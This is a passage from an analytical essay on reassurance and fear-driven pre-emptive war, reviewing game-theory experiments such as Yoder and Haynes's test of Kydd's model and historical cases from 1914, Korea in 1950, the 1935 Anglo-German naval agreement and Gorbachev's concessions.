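None of these games gave players a way to prove that they were benign. Yoder and Haynes tested one that did, Kydd's two-round game, in which a player can show good intent by taking the risk of holding back in the first round. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played at Purdue University for the payoffs of the running example, converted into cash. In the second round, each player's best outcome paid $1, and being attacked while holding back paid nothing.

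A computer paired the players at random and gave each a type. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes, α, ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. After seeing what their partner did in the first round, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were. In each session, players repeated the game between 24 and 43 times with new partners, which produced 8,046 observations.

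The gestures worked as Kydd had predicted. Hostile players often held back when the first-round stakes (α) were 0.2, but much less often at 0.4 and above. Benign players held back about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often at higher stakes. As a result, benign players made fewer than 60% of the peaceful gestures at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Participants' trust rose more after a gesture that put more money at risk. Benign pairs most often reached peace in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

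But benign pairs reached peace far less often than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of stakes and trust, and in 14 of them, benign pairs should always have ended at peace. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the share that did was highest when α was 0.6, at just over 40%. When trust was two thirds, the highest share was 54%, with α at 1. In that case the theory predicts peace even if the first round reveals nothing, because players already trust each other enough to hold back.

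Low trust prevented peace more often than Kydd's conclusion suggests. At a trust of one third, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to make peace at stakes from 0.4 to 1. Kydd's model predicts that, at this level of trust, gestures worth between 0.67 and 2 times the second round will separate benign players from hostile ones, so every benign pair should have made peace at stakes of 0.8 and 1. In preliminary trials at the same level of trust, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the theory predicts. A government that used Kydd's model to choose the size of a gesture might therefore make one that its rival was too frightened to return.

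One possible reason is that benign players worried that other benign players would attack out of fear. Suppose that trust is two thirds and a player has learned nothing from the first round. The player should hold back only if their partner will do so at least half the time, which requires at least three quarters of benign players to hold back. If slightly more than a quarter of them attack out of fear, the rest should attack too.

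This can't be the whole explanation. Yoder and Haynes also calculated what each choice would have earned against the way people actually played. When holding back in the first round was the better choice for a benign player, 43% of benign players still attacked. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, for example, holding back earned an average of 91 cents and attacking 65 cents.

Some of these players may have been unwilling to gamble even at good odds. But they also seem to have been too pessimistic. After a partner's peaceful gesture, players who had needlessly attacked raised their trust by 0.19 on average, while those who had held back raised theirs by 0.25. The attackers guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. People's behaviour didn't change much during a session, even after dozens of games.

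These pessimists behaved much as offensive realists would expect, but many benign players did take the risk. Still, one pessimist is enough to ruin a peaceful gesture, and neither side can tell beforehand whether its partner is one.

Few other experiments have dealt with reassurance. Yoder and Haynes mention a survey experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun on psychological bias in reassurance, and a laboratory experiment by Kai Quek on audience costs, the penalties that a leader's own public imposes for breaking a promise. Unlike Yoder and Haynes's experiment, which concerns taking a risk, Quek's therefore concerns tying hands.

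### Words, news and hope

Yoder and Haynes's players could not talk to each other. Charness and the team of Clark, Kay and Sefton both let players exchange messages in stag hunts, but came to different conclusions about whether promises help. In Aumann's example of such a game, holding back is the better choice only if the chance of an attack is at most one in eight, so the listener has to be very confident that the speaker will keep their word.

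In another respect, these experiments make reassurance easier, because both players know from the payoffs that the other is benign. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to a promise that might come from a hostile player.

Talk can help prevent war even when the speaker will later have a reason to break a promise. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a game in which a rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the rising power becomes more likely to win a war. Communication made wars less likely, as did repeated interaction, a smaller shift in power and giving the rising power a way to commit itself. In theory, a bare promise from the rising power should make no difference, so either people are more reluctant to break their word than the theory assumes or their opponents believe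 that they are. Those wars were preventive rather than pre-emptive, though, and people may find it harder to rely on a promise when an attack could come at any second.

Reassurance can also come from a third party. In the second experiment in *War or Peace?*, 127 American adults watched one of two CNN interviews about economic relations between the United States and China. One interview presented these relations as good for both countries, and the other as more of a contest. The participants then played the button game for up to $3 against Chinese and Japanese opponents.

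After the gloomier interview, participants struck Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. After the more positive one, the gap was three points, too small to distinguish from zero. The first group expected 59% of Chinese opponents to attack, and the second expected 51%. Even the second figure is well above the 33% at which striking becomes worthwhile.

This is weak evidence that good news prevents attacks. A difference this large between the interviews would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Nobody watched a neutral interview, so the whole difference may have come from the gloomy interview making attacks more likely. The interviews had no significant effect on trust in the Chinese people or government, but they did affect anger about China's rise, which averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale after the gloomy interview and 2.3 after the positive one.

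Halevy got a larger effect by changing how people felt before they played. Of the participants he had made hopeful, 31% pressed the button, compared with 50% of the control group. Making people happy or afraid had almost no effect, with strike rates of 51% and 49%. Fear may have made no difference because the game already frightened people.

The fall to 31% matters because it is just below the break-even chance of 33%. If everybody were as hopeful as these participants, and knew it, waiting would be slightly more profitable than striking, and peace could sustain itself. Halevy points out that hope can exist alongside fear, so encouraging hope may be possible without removing the threat. He suggests that partners tell each other they are committed to a shared future. But the experimenter created the hope in these games, and an opponent who tried to create it would face Aumann's objection.

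### Students playing for small sums

Most of these participants were students, and none could lose more than a modest amount of money. These limits matter little for the finding that fear alone can cause an attack. According to the theory, people with no other reason to fight can attack out of fear, and participants did so in several countries and at several levels of payment.

The rates of striking first are much less likely to carry over to governments. They vary widely even among students, and so do the differences between groups. In the Hokkaido experiment, 30% of men and 5% of women struck, while *War or Peace?* found no effect of gender in any of its three countries.

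Yoder and Haynes argue that their student sample strengthens their finding that people make more convincing gestures when the stakes are higher, because officials should do the same if they reason more carefully than undergraduates. But the sample weakens their finding on how often people make peace, because officials might do so more often than the students did. Yoder and Haynes cite research that found that military officers and students made significantly different choices, though that research used realistic policy scenarios instead of an abstract game.

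*War or Peace?* argues that the size of the payment matters little, because American students playing for $14 and American adults playing for $3 struck other Americans at similar rates. But the adults' game against other Americans was an unpaid practice round, so the comparison is not a fair test.

The theory's predictions depend on how bad a surprise attack is compared with the other outcomes, and experimenters can reproduce only part of that range. In the button games in the table, the second-strike loss, l, is at most about 0.8 on the scale where peace is worth 1 and mutual attack 0. For a country that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike, l is far higher. Such a country would need to be far more confident that the other side won't attack than people in these experiments were after any gesture or message.

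Governments also make decisions differently from students at a keyboard. In Mifune and colleagues' experiment, most of those who struck did so within a second of the start. Halevy thinks his results apply better to everyday relationships than to decisions by governments and armies, where institutions and standard procedures may outweigh a passing emotion.

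## Have assurances prevented wars?

Governments seem very rarely to strike first out of fear, although students in laboratory experiments often do. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive only if the attacker started it mainly because it expected the other side to attack soon. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, he found three such wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by attacking Egypt.

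These three wars all broke out after one side had offered an assurance. In 1914 the Tsar promised the German Kaiser that Russian troops would not provoke a war. In 1950 the United States said it had no designs on China. In May 1967 President Nasser told the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, that Egypt would not attack first. A list of wars is an unfair test of assurances, because it leaves out any crisis that an assurance helped to settle, but it can still show what frightened governments found lacking in the assurances they were offered.

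Israel, for example, could not have waited long even if it had believed Nasser. Betts (2003) explains in *Striking First* that Israel had to call up its reservists to match the Arab armies, and could not keep them away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Egypt had also closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Betts thinks the evidence of a coming attack was as good as such evidence ever gets, and calls Israel's war the only pre-emptive one that was clearly right to fight.

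### How rare is pre-emption?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the great powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their commitments to allies than to pre-empt each other, which would reduce Reiter's count to two cases. Stephen Van Evera, who has studied how first-strike advantages cause wars, thinks Reiter counts too few. One candidate is Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940, which Hitler ordered partly to arrive before the British, though Germany and Britain were already at war. Van Evera adds that the few pre-emptive wars were devastating, so their number understates the danger.

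*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) gives a much larger count. It estimates that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive, but its data don't separate the two. If this count and the earlier one are both roughly right, about 20 of the 23 were preventive. Lindley's method is crude because it assumes a defensive motive whenever a state that is content with the status quo attacks one that wants to change it. Still, the comparison suggests that governments that attack out of fear usually fear a longer-term threat, not an imminent attack. The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation.

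Pre-emption is rare, possibly for several reasons. Reiter's explanation is that leaders know a crisis may push them into a war they don't want, and use diplomacy to avoid it. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) adds that states prefer to keep the freedom to back down, which helps explain why crises almost never escalate into inadvertent wars.

Another reason is that striking first seldom brings a large enough advantage to outweigh the harm of war, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out. Betts emphasises that a government can rarely be sure whether its rival is preparing to attack or taking precautions, while the harm from starting a war is certain. Even a government that is sure of an attack may hold back. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders did not trust Egypt's intentions at all and expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day, but they decided against a pre-emptive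 strike because of the political damage it would do them, above all the loss of American support.

Schelling's regress, in which each side fears the other's fear, seems to be rarer still. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) suggest this is because states seldom see themselves as threats, so they don't expect others to fear them. That keeps them from panicking about a rival's fear, but they also may not think to reassure a frightened rival until it is too late.

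Pre-emptive wars are rare, but their rarity doesn't show how much assurances help prevent them. Fear may rarely be strong enough to cause an attack, in which case assurances rarely matter, or leaders may usually calm each other down in time, in which case assurances may matter a great deal and leave little trace. The cases in which assurances failed are better documented.

### The Tsar's word

On 30 July 1914, two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II agreed to mobilise the whole Russian army. The next day Kaiser Wilhelm II telegraphed that Nicholas could still save the peace of Europe by stopping the military measures that threatened Germany and Austria-Hungary. Nicholas had sent his own telegram, which crossed with Wilhelm's and is reproduced in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. He wrote that it was "technically impossible" to stop, but gave his solemn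 word that "my troops shall not make any provocative action" while talks with Austria over Serbia continued. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

Nicholas had promised not to use his army for the time being, but Germany was worried about the army being ready to fight. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* explains that Germany's plan to defeat France within six weeks assumed Russia would need about that long to assemble its troops. Even if Nicholas had sincerely kept his promise for two weeks, Germany would have lost a third of those six weeks if his army had kept assembling.

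To reassure Germany, Russia would have had to visibly halt its mobilisation. Nicholas refused because Austria-Hungary was mobilising too, and a halt would have left Russia exposed. He was like a benign player who finds the convincing gesture too dangerous to make. Both sides might have solved this by halting together, but they had only hours to arrange and verify it.

Germany secretly planned to begin its mobilisation with a surprise attack on Belgium. The Russians didn't know this and thought that armies could mobilise and then wait while diplomats talked, so a promise to hold still seemed useful. Germany couldn't explain why the promise was inadequate without revealing its plan. The Russians also feared being caught unprepared, and ordered general mobilisation partly because they expected Germany to prepare in secret and partly because of false reports that it had already begun.

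A better assurance might not have been enough, because German leaders also had a preventive motive. They expected Russia to keep growing stronger, and some preferred to fight in 1914 rather than later. But one cause of the urgency was a mistake about weapons rather than intentions. RAND's study describes an almost universal belief among European armies that attack had the advantage, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger. If the generals had understood this, each side could have risked waiting, even with little trust in the other.

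### American promises to China

The United States had more time to reassure China in 1950 and tried several times. On 5 January, President Truman announced that the United States wanted no bases on Taiwan, where the losing side in China's civil war had taken refuge, and would not use force to interfere in that war. Military historian Bevin Alexander's *The Quarantine of Taiwan* says the announcement dramatically cleared the air in Washington. But when North Korea invaded South Korea in June, Truman ordered that neither side in the civil war could attack the other across the Taiwan Strait. Alexander's *The Korean War* reports that in July Truman told Congress that the United States had no territorial ambitions in Taiwan and that the order did not prejudge the island's political future.

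Truman's January promise had lasted less than six months. He could fairly say that the Korean War had changed the situation, but the Chinese government still had to consider what other events might change American policy.

In the autumn, UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur drove the North Koreans back and followed them north. Their first orders, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, allowed only South Korean troops into the provinces bordering China. This restriction was a more informative assurance than anything Truman had said, because an American government that meant to invade China would have wanted its own army on the Yalu River, which forms most of the border. MacArthur lifted the restriction in late October. By the time Truman declared in November that the United States had never intended to carry the war into China, American troops were approaching the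 river and Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea.

Betts thinks American forces would almost certainly not have attacked China after reaching the Yalu. If so, the American promise was true but did not prevent China's attack. China could not tell the promise from what a hostile government would have said, and the United States had given up the restraint that would have supported it. An army on the border could also have attacked later, under a different president or after another crisis, so China's attack looks at least partly preventive, although Reiter counts it as pre-emptive.

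American commanders saw little need to do more. Korean War Online's *Korean Service* quotes an assessment of 28 October that the best time for China to intervene had "long since passed". The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more worried, but MacArthur continued towards the border.

China contributed to this misjudgment. In early October it warned through the Indian ambassador that it would enter the war if American troops crossed into North Korea, but American officials thought it was bluffing. China then said very little in public until its main attack in late November. The MIT course notes use China as an example of a state that hides its grievances because it needs surprise to win. A clear ultimatum about where American troops had to stop might have stopped them, but it might also have led them to prepare for an attack. Without one, the United States didn't know exactly what it needed to promise,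 just as Russia had not known in 1914.

Historians disagree about whether any promise could have worked. Many in the West long accepted that a threat to the border forced China to intervene. But in *China's Road to the Korean War*, Chen (1994) argues that Mao Zedong's reasons went well beyond border security to include his revolutionary aims at home and abroad. On this view, keeping American troops away from the Yalu would have removed only part of Mao's motive.

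### Hitler's naval agreement

Britain made the opposite mistake when it took some comfort from a false assurance, the naval agreement with Germany of 18 June 1935. Baliga and Sjöström use it as their example of an insincere Dove. The agreement limited the German fleet to 35% of British strength, and German submarines to 45%. According to German History in Documents and Images, Hitler arranged it to persuade the British government that he was willing to cooperate, after his open breach of the Treaty of Versailles had drawn intense criticism.

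Hitler had given up almost nothing. The Versailles treaty had limited Germany to a much smaller navy, so he was promising not to exceed a size that the treaty prohibited and that Germany would need years to reach. In Kydd's model, hostile players will copy a gesture that requires too little sacrifice. This one left Hitler better off than making no gesture, because Britain had approved a larger German navy.

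It isn't clear how far the British trusted Hitler. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* says that they hoped to prevent an arms race while keeping their naval superiority, which a government could want whether it was dealing with a friend or an enemy. *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935* lists several of historians' interpretations, including that Britain was trying to win Hitler's favour at France's expense and that it wanted a general system of naval limits.

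But at least some officials came to see the agreement as evidence of Germany's goals. A later British government paper, reproduced on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, warned that a German withdrawal would create "a present state of uncertainty as to Germany's intentions". It also judged that Germany was unlikely to go much above 35% in the next few years anyway, because it was short of raw materials and foreign currency and was prioritizing its army and air force. Germany's compliance therefore revealed very little about its goals, since a hostile Germany would have complied too. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, a few months before he invaded Poland.

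Neither side was about to strike in 1935, so the agreement neither prevented nor encouraged a pre-emptive attack. It did harm Britain by causing a quarrel with France when the two needed to stand together against Germany.

### Gorbachev's concessions

The strongest case for reassurance is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made concessions that were much harder to fake than Hitler's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was also the first arms treaty between the two countries under which each let the other's inspectors onto its soil.

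In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, without asking for anything in return. He said he would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained and equipped to cross rivers under fire. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell later that year, he did not use force to save them.

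Kydd reads these steps as costly signals. A Soviet Union that planned to expand would have been very reluctant to take them, because it would have given up territory and forces it needed. The river-crossing units are the clearest example, since they were much more useful for invading Western Europe than for defending the Soviet Union.

His critics reply that the Soviet Union had little choice. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in global production had put it under much greater economic pressure than scholars had realised. In their view, this pressure explains both the Soviet retreat and the new ideas Gorbachev used to justify it. In a separate article, Wohlforth argues that appeasing the stronger superpower was Moscow's best response to its decline. He points out that Moscow had already been reluctant to use force against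 the Polish opposition in 1980 and 1981.

Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* gives other evidence that the retreat began before Gorbachev. It cites research showing that earlier leaders had capped the growth of military spending and privately abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claim to a right to use force to keep its allies communist. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the influence of Gorbachev and other "new thinkers". Economic trouble may explain why Soviet leaders wanted a change but not why they chose to retreat, since a declining power can also cling to what it has or fight before it gets weaker.

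How much the Soviet concessions should have reassured Washington depends on how likely a hostile Soviet government was to make them too. Suppose Washington thought there was a 20% chance that the Soviet Union was benign. A benign government would make all three concessions, while a hostile one would have a 50% chance of making each, independently of the others. Washington's estimate that the Soviet Union was benign should then rise to 33% after one concession, 50% after two and 67% after three. But if there was a 50% chance that economic pressure would force a hostile government to make all three, and it would otherwise make none, the estimate should rise to 33% after the first concession and stay there after the second and third.

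Soviet decline therefore weakens the concessions as evidence of Soviet goals, but they could still reassure. Tank divisions that have been withdrawn can't take part in a surprise attack, whatever the reason they left. The earlier retreat also shows that the other side has to know about a concession to be reassured by it. Soviet leaders privately gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine in 1980 and 1981, but Washington didn't know, and in 1983 Reagan called their country an evil empire.

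### Did Washington change its mind?

Reagan clearly came to trust Gorbachev, at least in part. *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask 'What next?'* (The World, 2019) describes him joking with Gorbachev at the signing of the INF Treaty in December 1987. In Moscow the following May, he told a reporter that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. The historian Kieninger credits Secretary of State George Shultz with using arms control talks to give the two leaders good experiences of each other. Kieninger also writes that Reagan came to see nuclear weapons, rather than Soviet communism, as the main enemy. *Geneva to Moscow*, a study of the four summits between 1985 and 1988, also treats personal trust as important.

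This trust had limits. At the signing Reagan repeated his favourite Russian proverb, "trust but verify", and the treaty's inspections meant he didn't have to rely on Gorbachev's word. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, did not automatically share the trust, and began his term in January 1989 with a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that month that the Cold War was not over, weeks after Gorbachev announced his troop cuts.

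Bush's government became much less wary of the Soviet Union after it let its allies go. In July 1990 the NATO countries proposed that they and the members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, jointly declare that they were no longer adversaries. This timing fits Kydd's argument that larger sacrifices are more convincing, since losing Eastern Europe was a far greater sacrifice than giving up the INF missiles. It also fits the simpler explanation that Washington had less to fear from a country without its allies and forward bases. American officials saw Soviet power and apparent Soviet goals change at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much each change reassured them.

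Rosato examines the same years in *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his book on great powers' intentions, and doubts that the two governments were confident each other's goals were benign. Scowcroft's caution and Reagan's insistence on inspection support this view. But two governments can stay at peace with much less than confidence if their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

That same security makes it hard to credit Gorbachev's concessions with preventing a war. Neither government seems to have been close to attacking in 1985, and each could have retaliated if the other had. The concessions did reduce the danger in a future crisis. Under the INF Treaty, the United States gave up all its Pershing II missiles in West Germany by 1991. These missiles could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and Soviet leaders had feared that they would be used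 in a surprise attack.
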